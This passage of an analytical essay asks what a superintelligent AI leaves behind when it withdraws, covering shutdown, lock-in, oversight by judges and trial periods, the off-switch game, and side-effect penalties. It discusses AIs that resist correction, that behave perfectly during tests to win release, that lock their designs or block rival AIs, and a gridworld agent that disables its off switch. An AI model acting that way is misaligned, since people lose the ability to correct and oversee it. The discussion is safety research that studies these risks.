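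The AI's actions also depend on how it views copies of itself. If it regards every copy as part of itself, it has a reason to destroy them all, and Goldstein and Robinson mention that it might destroy the whole world to be certain. If it thinks splitting in two is a kind of death, it could satisfy its goal by leaving two AIs in place of one.

### Orderly shutdown under CEV

Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI leaves if it judges that people's extrapolated wishes are against having it or are too chaotic to extrapolate. Nobody has to vote or complain, because the AI is supposed to predict their objections. If it predicts wrongly, it could leave too soon or stay too long.

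What the AI leaves behind depends on when it decides to shut down. If it hasn't yet changed anything, the world stays much as it was. After that, its changes remain unless people's extrapolated wishes also call for it to undo them first. Yudkowsky was wary of early steps that would be hard to reverse. For example, he didn't want the AI to start by extrapolating each person separately and giving each their own wish, because any mistake in the rules for how those wishes interact would then be permanent. The AI can move from humanity's shared wishes to individual ones later, but it can't move back.

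### Drifting into inactivity

An AI might also stop working without anyone planning it. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (Menezes, 2016) illustrates this with a sliding puzzle of eight numbered tiles. The AI's utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, gives it 100 − *n* if it puts the tiles in order after *n* moves, and −*n* while they are out of order. In the paper's example, the AI can solve the puzzle in two moves, for a score of 98.

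Suppose the AI can also rewrite its utility function so that every state scores infinity. Nothing it does with the tiles can score higher, so it rewrites the function and leaves the puzzle unsolved. Menezes argues that people couldn't prevent a superintelligence from doing this, because it could defeat any protection people could design. He concludes that every superintelligence that people design, as opposed to one that evolves, will eventually become inert.

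Drift into inactivity seems possible but not inevitable, because it depends on which utility function the AI uses to judge a rewrite of that function. Menezes uses the new one. If the AI used its existing function, a rewrite on the first move would score −1, because the tiles would still be out of order, so the AI would prefer to solve the puzzle for 98. Yudkowsky expected an AI that maximises a fixed utility function to stop anyone from tampering with it.

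If the AI did stop, the trigger would be a discovery about its own program, unrelated to the state of the world. It might therefore stop after changing the lives of only half the population. Its machines and subordinate agents could carry on, and the AI itself would still exist, but dormant.

Menezes also considers that the AI might leave behind something more dangerous, an evolutionary process among artificial agents that it started before discovering the rewrite. The agents best at persisting would spread, and they wouldn't become inert. He can't say how likely this is, but stronger protection for the utility function would give the AI more time to start such a process.

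### Why an AI might lock its work in place

An AI that stays can repair its work if people change it, but one that plans to leave and cares what happens afterwards has to prevent unwanted changes in advance. Goldstein and Robinson describe a related case where an AI plans to shut down temporarily and first sets up cyber defences so that people can't disable it permanently while it is "asleep". The same reasoning could lead a departing AI to defend the design it leaves behind.

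Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI values its design at 100, and there is a 20% chance that people will change it and reduce its value to 40, a loss of 60. If the AI stays, it can undo the change and lose only 1. It could also lock the design, making it very hard to alter. Locking it means a loss of 2 but cuts the chance of a change to 1%. The AI's expected losses, including the loss from locking, are as follows.

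| | Design left open | Design locked |
|---|---|---|
| AI stays | 0.2 | 2.01 |
| AI leaves | 12 | 2.6 |

The AI has no use for a lock while it stays, but locking saves it 9.4 units if it leaves. This assumes that its goal covers the period after its exit, that it expects people to make changes it would dislike, and that it can prevent those changes without much loss to its goal. It also assumes that the AI can't come back or leave a caretaker to act for it, and that its goal gives it no reason to avoid locking.

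A goal that values people's later choices would weaken the last assumption. In this example, the AI would leave the design open if it valued people's freedom to change it at more than 9.4 units. It would also do so if it thought their changes were as likely to gain 60 units as to lose 60, since locking the design would then lose 2 units and save none on average. But the AI must value choices that people make for themselves. If it only wants them to approve of its design later, it has a reason to shape them into people who will.

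An AI with a near-miss error is especially likely to get this wrong. In the earlier example, people could make the world much better by taking resources from health and comfort to restore their lost liberty, but this would lower the AI's proxy score. The AI would therefore treat their repair as damage and have an incentive to prevent it.

Good values might sometimes favour making a choice irreversible too. Yudkowsky guessed that whatever replaced coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) might include a bill of rights that bound every later system, even if people changed their minds. He refused to write one into the AI himself because he thought at least three of any ten rights he set down would be wrong.

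An AI that only wants to shut down has no stake in the future of its design, so this argument gives it no reason to lock any of it. But if it wants to stay off permanently, it might try to stop anyone from switching it on again. People then couldn't call it back for repairs.

### Asking a judge first

The AI could let somebody check its plan before it acts. Yudkowsky considers a Last Judge for CEV, a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and can accept or reject all of it but can't edit it. He also thinks the programmers may switch the AI off before the final decision to set it going, but may not steer it towards a result they like.

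Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, describes the risks of both looking at the predicted future and refusing to look. If the ancient Greeks had built such an AI, they might have seen a good future, been horrified that it had no glorious deaths in battle, and overruled it. If they had virtuously refused to look, a fault in the AI might have turned their world into paperclips. The predicted future could also contain things that take control of the viewer's mind. One suggestion is to put the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that no other information gets out.

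Yudkowsky worries that a judge would give the past a veto over the future. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but he thinks most of them would still recoil from interracial marriage. He expects even a good future to contain something that would horrify people today, so a judge's horror would be weak evidence of a mistake. But he was also reluctant to trust an AI that nobody had checked, and he left open whether a judge would be necessary. The case for a judge is stronger when the AI will remove itself, because its makers can try again after a mistaken 0, but a mistaken 1 may be permanent.

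But Yudkowsky would allow the programmers only about three attempts, which gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future. He says anyone who needs more than that is incompetent, and that even one failure should make a team rethink its whole strategy before it tries again. Arbital also argues for stopping early, because after a dozen attempts, the one that passes is probably just the first whose remaining flaws are all hidden.

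Stuart Armstrong's 2014 essay *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* examines this danger. A siren world looks irresistible to whoever judges it but conceals something terrible. Armstrong first imagines an evil AI that designs such a world on purpose, but he argues that a sufficiently thorough search could find one without any evil AI, because it looks for whatever appeals most to the judge, which may be quite different from what is best. He recommends a more limited search that settles for something good enough.

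Suppose a judge approves 90% of good worlds and only 1% of bad ones. If 90% of the proposed worlds are good, about 99.9% of those the judge approves will be good. But if only one proposal in a thousand is good, the figure falls to about 8%. A search for attractive worlds could lower it further, because it would favour the bad worlds that this judge can't detect.

### What a trial period proves

People could also live under the design for a while before the AI leaves. Suppose that the AI tries it in several communities, and call one community living under it for one year a community-year. If the chance of failure is *p* in every community-year, and failures are independent, the chance of getting through 100 of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this equal to 5%:

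(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.03.

A record of 100 community-years without a failure is still compatible with a failure rate of about 3% a year. At that rate, the chance of another 100 without a failure is only about 5%.

The true failure rate may be much lower than the upper bound, so the bound isn't a forecast. Someone who started out treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely would now put the chance of another 100 clean community-years at 101/201, or about 50%. That isn't very reassuring if the design will be permanent. A design that fails at a rate of 1% a year would pass the first trial about 37% of the time. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1% a year would take almost 3,000 community-years without a failure.

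The independence assumption is also generous, because all the communities would share one design and its flaws. If a hidden fault would strike them all at once, a hundred communities observed for a year provide only one independent observation, and the upper bound is 95%. A year of observation also can't reveal harm that takes thirty years to appear. A single community observed for a century might reveal it, but people elsewhere might respond differently.

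The AI could affect the result too. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that a dangerous AI might behave perfectly during any test to get released. Even a well-meaning AI would spoil the trial if it quietly fixed problems, because the communities need to show that they can manage without it. It would have to go dormant for the whole trial, and people would need a reliable way to wake it if something went wrong.

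## Why the people left behind may be unable to repair the result

An error in the lasting design does harm until somebody repairs it. Once the AI has withdrawn, people have to make the repair, and they can do so only if they notice the error, agree that it is one, have the means to fix it, and act in time.

Stephen and his neighbours on Mars notice what is wrong at once, because they remember their wives. They also come fairly close to agreement, since roughly nine in ten people wanted the AI dead. But someone who wanted that may not want everyone moved back, and the new partners will presumably have their own views. People also lack the means to move everyone back, and by the time they can travel, many of the marriages they wanted to save will be over.

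A repair depends on meeting all four requirements, so people can be unlikely to succeed even if they are likely to meet each one. If they have an 80% chance of meeting each requirement, given that they have met the ones before it, their chance of making the repair is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

The odds of repair change over time. People who lived before the AI can compare the result with what they remember, but people born later can't. As people build their lives around a flaw, more of them stand to lose something from its removal. Technology may improve, but by the time people have the means to repair the flaw, they might have forgotten what went wrong.

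Even an obvious harm can be hard to trace to its cause. Suppose people under the new rules gradually stop having children. This could be a fault in the design, or what healthy people do when they have centuries ahead of them. An honest AI could have told them which it was if it had stayed.

### Changes that resist repair

Some losses are impossible for anyone to repair. If a species dies out and nobody has kept a record of it, many different animals will fit the remaining evidence, and no amount of intelligence will be enough to work out which of them existed. Even a good DNA archive would lack the songs that young songbirds learn from older birds. An AI that stayed couldn't recover the missing information either unless it had kept a copy, but it might well have one. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI which extrapolates people's wishes might use a complete readout of each person's brain. It would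 then have a record, possibly the only one, of what everyone was like before it changed anything. If it deleted itself along with its files, it would destroy that record.

People may know exactly what is wrong with a machine and still be unable to repair it if nobody understands how it works. Suppose the guards that prevent lethal violence on Mars start to block a new kind of surgery. Everyone sees the problem and wants it fixed, but nobody knows how the guards tell a surgeon from a murderer. Switching the guards off, if that is possible, would also remove the protection. People could instead experiment with repairs. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of fixing the guards, a 1% chance of wrecking them, and otherwise does nothing. The chance of a fix before a wreck is then 5/6, or about 83%. The remaining 17% risk may be acceptable if there is a spare set of guards, but it is rather alarming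 if everyone's safety depends on the only set.

The rules an AI leaves behind may also give nobody the authority to change them. This is why Yudkowsky calls starting from individual extrapolated wishes, rather than humanity's shared ones, "a one-way hatch". Each person's wishes would apply only to their own part of the world, so nobody's wishes would have authority over the rules that divide the world into parts.

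Yudkowsky worries particularly about infants. A six-month-old may have no wish to become an ordinary adult, because that intention belongs to the parents and, in a sense, the genes. An AI that followed only the infant's own extrapolated wishes might turn it into a quite different kind of mind, and nobody else would have a say. He admits that a later civilization might approve of this. In that case humanity's shared wishes could still permit it, but starting from individual wishes would settle the matter before anyone had thought it through.

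This is a good argument for putting off the choice, but a shared start isn't neutral either. It counts the people alive at the time and lets them decide whether to include others later, such as chimpanzees, who have no way to include themselves if those people never do.

Yudkowsky found a similar trap in his own draft, which made any large change depend on something like a political compromise. Abolishing that requirement would itself have required a compromise. The problem is clearest under a unanimity rule. If each of 1,000 people independently has a 99% chance of supporting a change, the chance that all of them support it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A proposal to relax the unanimity rule would have the same chance of passing.

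If the AI alters people's minds, they may not want a repair. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill argues that the citizens of a future dictatorship would probably support it because somebody would have designed them to. Their rulers wouldn't need to watch them. A well-meaning AI could also remove the wish for a repair, for example by making Stephen perfectly content to live without his wife. His AI was banned from changing minds, which led it to separate men and women but left them able to object.

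MacAskill also describes self-protecting preferences. A man might choose to have both a desire to obey his religious teacher and a desire to keep that desire. If he had only the first, he could still give it up after hearing a good argument.

People's approval of how the AI altered their minds doesn't show whether the alteration harmed or helped them. People also approve of some beneficial changes. Those who recover from severe depression, for example, are usually glad of it and wouldn't want to go back. A group whose minds the AI had never altered would provide a useful comparison, although everyone else might come to regard them as ill.

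Distance can also put a mistake out of reach. MacAskill estimates that the Sun's total energy output over minutes or hours could send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles them first may keep them indefinitely. An AI could send out all these craft and delete itself soon after. Suppose a craft leaves at 99% of the speed of light and people discover a mistake in its instructions a year later. A radio message sent immediately will take 99 years to catch the craft, which will by then be 99 light years away. MacAskill imagines craft that build radio telescopes on arrival and listen for further instructions. This would help if the craft were built to obey the people sending those instructions.

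### Errors that somebody keeps in force

Researchers often call this kind of permanence "lock-in". Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define the term in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if there was real uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards. MacAskill, who adopts this definition, points out that the word suggests a state nobody can leave, whereas in some of the cases that concern him most, the people in power could change things but never do.

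Whether the AI's withdrawal ends lock-in depends on how lock-in is defined. *What is lock-in* describes a narrower definition that Riedel proposed earlier, under which an AGI's values are locked in if it alone makes the world's highest-level decisions and its values never change. On this definition, withdrawal ends the lock-in unless something with the same values takes the AI's place. The post also gives a broader definition, under which any property of the world is locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. Lock-in of this kind may continue after the AI withdraws.

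An AI's departure helps if the AI was enforcing an error, but makes matters worse if only the AI could have undone it. If Stephen's AI had stayed and turned back every ship that tried to leave Mars, its later disappearance would have solved the problem, because people could have flown home. But the AI had left people without industry, and its disappearance did not restore it.

Drawing on *AGI and Lock-in*, MacAskill explains how a world government might preserve a constitution indefinitely. It could train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, put the AGI in charge of the police and armed forces, and store copies of the AGI in several places. The government could periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they had meant by the US Constitution. People would gain very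 little from a superintelligence's departure if it left a system like this behind as a caretaker.

People can keep an error in force too, especially if they benefit from it. MacAskill describes what he calls lock-in escape velocity, in which a government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Even if each step has only a 95% chance of success, the government has about a 60% chance of getting through ten of them, which would take 10,230 years. If it could never secure more than 10 years at a time, the same period would require 1,023 steps, and its chances would be practically zero. People who want to repair the AI's design may therefore have to act within a few years of its withdrawal, before those who want to keep the flaw have secured their position.

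This is all fairly speculative. *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, identifies lock-in as a weak point in his case that this century could be the most important in history, and he calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* has since made a much fuller argument, but nobody has observed a society of the kind it describes. An obvious objection is that societies have always been in flux and the effects of almost everything fade. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball is unpredictable while the wheel spins but always comes to rest. He thinks societies have kept changing because people die, rulers can't fix their successors' values, inventions upset the existing order and rivals compete. Advanced technology could end each of these.

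An AI that improves the world and leaves might itself end some of the changes that help people correct mistakes. If nobody ages, the founders of the new order may never hand over to anyone. MacAskill cites Max Planck's view that science usually advances as older scientists die and others replace them, and he suggests that moral progress may work the same way. Ending ageing would be wonderful, but it could slow the correction of every other mistake. Stephen's neighbours still face plenty of upheaval because they have to reinvent industry from nothing, but errors might last much longer in a world where the AI had already invented everything worth inventing.

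### Leaving compared with staying

Suppose a flaw in the design makes people lose 1 unit of value a year. They will lose 10 units if they take 10 years to repair it, and 200 if they take 200 years. An AI that stays might repair the flaw sooner, but it might also make the flaw worse. The table uses invented numbers to show the total loss under four assumptions.

| | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 200 years |
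|---|---|---|---|
| AI leaves, and the flaw stays the same | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| AI stays, and people get it to repair the flaw after 10 years | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AI stays, resists correction and enlarges the flaw by 1% a year | 10.5 | 64.5 | 632 |
| AI stays, ignores people and shrinks the flaw by 5% a year | 8.0 | 18.5 | 20 |

The AI in the second row is corrigible. Thorstad quotes a 2015 definition by the computer scientist Nate Soares and colleagues, under which a corrigible AI should accept correction and tend to repair safety measures that break. Some accounts also require it to do nothing to bring about its own shutdown, but Thorstad drops that condition because an AI whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. Such an AI could help people notice an error as well as repair it.

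The third row fits an AI whose goal omits something people value. It treats their complaints as obstacles, and as it grows more capable, it takes more of whatever its goal omits. Over 200 years, this AI does more than three times as much damage as one that leaves.

In the fourth row, the AI wants what people want but has a mistaken belief about them. It never listens to anyone, but it gradually discovers the mistake by itself and causes a tenth of the loss that people would have suffered if it had left. An AI that resists correction therefore shouldn't always leave.

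Unfortunately, these AIs could be hard to tell apart early on. After ten years, the largest and smallest losses in the table differ by only about 2.5 units. If people have to choose at the start between a staying AI that is either corrigible or like the one in the third row, and *p* is the chance that it is corrigible, their expected loss over 200 years is

10*p* + 632(1 − *p*).

This is less than 200 only if *p* is above about 69%. If people could make the repair by themselves within 50 years of the AI's departure, they would need to be about 94% sure it was corrigible before letting it stay. The case for letting the AI leave is therefore stronger when people are better at making repairs.

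The table covers only the flaw. An AI that stays might also do a lot of further good, or leave people less able to run their own lives.

### When an uncertain AI gains by asking people

Whether an AI that stays will accept correction depends partly on how sure it is of its own values. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple model. A robot is considering an action that would be worth *U* to a person. It wants to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know *U*. It can act without asking, which yields *U*, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

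If she is rational, she allows the action whenever *U* is at least 0. Waiting is then worth the expected value of whichever is larger, *U* or 0, so the robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other options, is

Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E stands for the expected value. The main theorem is that Δ is never negative if the person is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. The robot welcomes her decision because it learns something from it. If she switches it off, the action must have been bad for her, and the robot didn't want to do anything bad for her.

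Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI thinks a change has an 80% chance of benefiting people by 10 units and a 20% chance of harming them by 20. If it acts without asking, the expected benefit is 8 − 4 = 4 units. If it asks first, people will stop it in the bad case, so the expected benefit is 8 units, 4 more than if it acts without asking.

This depends on people judging well. If they make the wrong decision with probability *e* in either case, asking is worth 8 − 12*e*, which is better than acting alone only if *e* is below a third. An AI that was 99% sure the change was good would ask only if people erred less than about 2% of the time. One that was completely certain would gain nothing by asking perfect judges and would lose by asking anyone who sometimes made mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool by himself.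 It would be irresponsible for the car to offer him an off switch, and a superintelligence might consider everyone's judgment as unreliable as a toddler's.

The same reasoning applies to repair. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) applies the model to any situation where a machine can leave a decision to a person, and allows for many more patterns of human error. Suppose the AI in the example makes the change first, then stays to undo it if people ask. If undoing it leaves people *c* units worse off than before the change, the AI expects 8 − 0.2*c* units, assuming they judge correctly. This is more than the 4 units it expects from making the change and leaving, as long as *c* is less than 20. That condition holds whenever undoing an unwanted change is better for people than living with it.

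In this model, an uncertain AI therefore has a reason to stay. The robot in the original game also has no incentive to switch itself off if the person is rational. But the model leaves out the possibility that people would run their own lives better without the AI, which was the reason for wanting it to go. Suppose its presence leaves them 1 unit worse off. The AI that is 80% sure still gains 4 units by asking, so it should stay. At 99%, it gains only 0.2, so it should leave. This could be a sensible exit rule for an AI that knew how reliable its judgement was. An overconfident AI would leave too early, and would be hard to correct if something kept it from leaving.

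Uncertainty helps only if the AI is uncertain about the right things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which a mistake in the programmers' description of possible values removes the AI's incentive to obey a shutdown command. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to serve a person's goals while learning what they are.) For example, an AI might be unsure how people weigh health against comfort but have a model of their values that leaves out liberty. If people complained that they had lost their liberty, it could only conclude that they were confused about health and comfort. Carey recommends looking for systems that would follow shutdown commands even if most of their programming were wrong, for example because one small part, checked by engineers, was right. That seems a much better safeguard against near-miss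 errors than uncertainty alone.

Even an AI with exactly the right goal may sometimes have good reason not to ask. The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their example, a woman wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code that works on only one of them, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

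| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks before running code, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running it has an average value of −1, and to agree on version 2.0, where the average is +2. She and the AI then expect 1 unit. They expect 7/4 units if the AI runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, because a mistake with the older code does little harm, while the newer code could crash her computer.

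A superintelligence would know many things that people didn't, so it might often be in this position. Garber and colleagues show that people could safely make every decision if the AI could tell them everything it had observed, but a superintelligence could hardly do that. More limited communication can even lead the AI to ask less often. People living with such an AI couldn't conclude that its values were wrong just because it sometimes acted without asking, so a real error would be harder to notice.

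### Building a second AI

People could still build another superintelligence and ask it to repair the first one's work. This could give them almost all the means they lack. A second AI might understand machinery that people can't, and its makers would know of at least one mistake to avoid.

Even a second AI could not recover information that no longer exists. It might not help with altered minds either, because people who were content with the flaw would probably want the AI to preserve it. Whoever built the second AI could act without anyone else's agreement, so some people might see the repair as a conquest.

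Whether people could build a new superintelligence to repair the design depends on what the first AI did about rivals. An AI that wanted its design to last would have a strong reason to prevent new superintelligences, since nothing else would be so capable of changing it. In MacAskill's account of an AGI that enforces a constitution, the AGI's duties include watching for attempts to build military or police AIs that aren't loyal to that constitution. A block on superintelligence might have to go further and restrict powerful computers in general, which would also make it harder for people to study the machinery by themselves. Such a block would remove the most likely means of repairing the first AI's mistakes, but without it, the next superintelligence could overwrite the whole design, including the good parts.

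Which is worse depends on how good the design is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the flawed design is worth 70, a repaired one would be worth 100, and a second AI that went badly wrong would leave people with 0. If *r* is the chance that a second AI makes the repair and *k* is the chance that it causes a disaster, leaving people free to build one changes the expected value by

30*r* − 70*k*.

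People should want that freedom only if a repair is at least 2.3 times as likely as a disaster. But if the flawed design is worth only 20, the change is 80*r* − 20*k*, and the freedom is worth having as long as a disaster is less than four times as likely as a repair.

An AI with a near-miss error is badly placed to decide whether to block a second AI. It may believe that its design is already worth 100, in which case it sees nothing for a second AI to repair and will want a block if there is any chance of disaster. The worse its mistake, the more people need a second AI, but the first AI is unaware of that need.

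A temporary block might be a reasonable compromise, but it could still delay repairs. Goertzel's AI nanny would enforce one for up to 200 years. If the nanny had made a mistake that harmed people every year and that only its successor could repair, the harm could accumulate until the successor arrived.

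## Restricting the AI to changes that can be undone

Since people may be unable to repair what the AI leaves behind, its makers might allow it to make only changes that people could undo. Researchers have tried something similar with far simpler agents, many of which move around small grids and push crates. These agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Designers may forget to penalize the agent for breaking a vase in its way, so the researchers want a general rule that protects the vase anyway.

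### A price on irreversible change

The simplest rule would be a ban on any action that makes the starting state unreachable. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that an agent under this ban could never make an omelette, however much somebody wanted one, because it can't unbreak the eggs. They prefer a penalty, so that the agent will break eggs for an omelette but will take a slightly longer route to save a vase. At step *t*, the agent receives

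*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *β* · *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁).

Here *r* is the reward for taking action *a*ₜ in state *s*ₜ, and *s*ₜ₊₁ is the resulting state. The baseline *s*′ₜ₊₁ is the state it is compared with, *d* measures how much the two differ, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty.

The measure *d* is built from reachability, which is how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*:

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max over *π* of E[*γ*ᴺ].

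*N* is the number of steps the agent needs to get from *x* to *y* if it follows the policy *π* (a rule for choosing actions), and E is the expected value, as before. The discount *γ* is at most 1, and values below 1 make slow routes count for less. If *γ* is 1, *R* is the agent's best chance of ever reaching *y* from *x*.

An obvious choice for *d* is unreachability, 1 − *R*(*s*ₜ; *s*′ₜ). But this hits its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking ninety-nine more. Krakovna and colleagues replace it with relative reachability:

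*d*(*s*ₜ; *s*′ₜ) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s*′ₜ; *s*) − *R*(*s*ₜ; *s*), 0).

The sum runs over every state *s* in the set *S* of possible states, and |*S*| is the number of states. For each state, the formula compares how reachable it is from the baseline with how reachable it is now. It counts only losses in reachability and averages them over all the states.

Suppose, for example, four squares form a corridor, with the agent in the first and a crate in the second. The agent can push the crate but can't pull it or get past it. Six arrangements are possible, and the agent can reach all of them from the start. If it pushes the crate once, it can still reach five, so it has lost 1/6. If it pushes again, the crate is stuck against the end wall, and the agent can reach only three. The task gives a reward of 0.4 for clearing the second square and another 0.1 if the crate ends up against the wall.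 With *γ* and *β* both equal to 1, the starting state as the baseline, and a single penalty at the end, the results are as follows.

| | Reward | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Reward minus relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One push | 0.4 | 1 | 1/6 | 0.23 |
| Two pushes | 0.5 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

With the relative reachability penalty, the agent pushes once and stops. The unreachability penalty is the same for one push as for two, so an agent that pushes at all under it will push twice.

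Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which considers goals instead of states. The designers give the agent some auxiliary goals. It doesn't pursue them, but it pays for changing its ability to achieve them:

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

The sum runs over the auxiliary goals *i*, and ∅ means doing nothing. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent can expect from goal *i* if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then pursues that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The agent's adjusted reward is

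*r*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* · Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*),

where Scale(*s*) = Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅) is its total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing for one step, and *λ* plays the same part as *β*.

Suppose the auxiliary goals in the corridor are to have the crate in the second, third or fourth square, and each is worth 1 if the agent can achieve it, however long it takes. The first push makes one of the three goals unachievable, so the scaled penalty is 1/3. The second push makes one of the remaining two unachievable, so the penalty is 1/2. With *λ* = 0.67, the first push is worth 0.4 − 0.22 = 0.18 and the second is worth 0.1 − 0.34 = −0.24, so the agent again pushes once.

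Turner and colleagues chose auxiliary goals at random, without reference to anything people care about, and the method still worked. They attribute this to the overlap between abilities. A robot that breaks a factory machine loses the ability to make every kind of widget it could make, so preserving its ability to make any one kind also helps preserve its ability to make the kind its owners want.

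### Choosing the baseline

The effect of a penalty depends heavily on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tested several measures and baselines in small gridworlds. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes, averaged the results over 20 runs, and scaled them from 0 for the behaviour they wanted to avoid to 1 for the behaviour they wanted.

In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, the person eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change, and the agent takes the dish off the belt to prevent this. Agents with the relative reachability penalty scored 0 here, while agents with no penalty scored 0.8. An AI with this baseline might prevent people from making lasting changes, such as having children.

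The baseline can instead be the state the world would have reached if the agent had never acted. This protects the lunch but creates a problem when a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt. The agent earns 50 points for rescuing the vase. Since the vase would have broken without the agent, an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, so the agent collects its points and then puts the vase back on the belt. Agents with the time-discounted version of relative reachability scored 0, while agents with no penalty scored 0.98. An AI about to leave might likewise cure a disease, take the credit, and then bring the disease back.

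A better baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so it penalizes each change only once. With this baseline, both relative reachability and an AUP-style measure did well in all the gridworlds where Krakovna and colleagues tested them. But if the agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing would crash the car and spill any coffee in it, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling the coffee itself. The agent must also predict delayed effects, because a vase that it puts on a conveyor belt may not break until several steps later. This matters especially for an AI that withdraws, because nearly all its important effects are delayed.

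Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds. In each one, the agent could earn 1 point for completing its task and received a hidden penalty of 2 points if it caused a particular side effect.

| | Traps a crate in a corner | Bumps into a person | Disables its off switch | Saves a vase, then puts it back | Blocks a pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Relative reachability | no | no | yes | yes | no |
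| AUP without planning | no | no | yes | no | no |
| AUP with planning | no | no | no | no | no |

The planning agents could look nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world, which helped in the off-switch test because shutdown came only after a delay. AUP's penalty on gains in ability also helped. An agent that avoids shutdown can do more than one that is off, and a measure that counts only losses does not penalise that gain. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it adopted AUP's baseline and also counted gains.

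These worlds are very small, and Krakovna and colleagues admit that exact relative reachability is impractical in much more complex ones because it compares every pair of states.

### Penalties that block useful change

An AI that is supposed to end ageing has to make an enormous change. A penalty strong enough to prevent every serious mistake might also prevent that change. Penalising increases in what the AI can do makes the problem worse, because the AI can hardly improve the world without them.

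Withdrawal also counts as an impact. In the AUP gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced the agent's ability to achieve any auxiliary goal to zero. Finishing therefore incurred the largest possible penalty, leaving a net reward of 1 − *λ*. When *λ* was above 1, the agent never finished. An AI under the same rule might never leave unless its makers exempted the exit from the penalty.

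Nobody knows the right weight in advance either. In the corridor, any *β* between 0.3 and 2.4 makes the agent push exactly once, but we can easily work out that range only because we already know the right answer. Krakovna and colleagues tuned *β* using a performance score hidden from the agent, and nobody has such a score for the real world. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP with a method that adjusts *λ* as the system runs and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. That seems useful for a system that makes thousands of small decisions, but less useful for an AI that rebuilds the world once.

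Relative reachability also gives every state equal weight. Losing a species or an arrangement of pebbles matters only through the number of states the loss makes unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from people, which would help. But if the AI misunderstood what people valued, its idea of an acceptable loss would contain the same near-miss error as its goal.

### Agents that learn to undo

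Other researchers have let agents learn for themselves which actions they can reverse. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained one policy to do a task and another to reset the environment afterwards. Before each action, the agent estimated how well the reset policy could recover from it. If the estimate was too low, the reset policy took over immediately.

Sometimes the agent got stuck anyway and needed an outside reset. In a gridworld with squares that the agent could enter but never leave, raising the threshold for action from 0 to 0.4 reduced these resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to learn the task. A simulated robot pushing a puck learned somewhat more slowly with this method than with ordinary training, but eventually earned the same reward with half as many outside resets. A simulated running robot that could fall off a cliff needed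 about a tenth as many and ended up running better. However, the reset policy had to learn from mistakes, and someone outside the simulation was always available to undo them.

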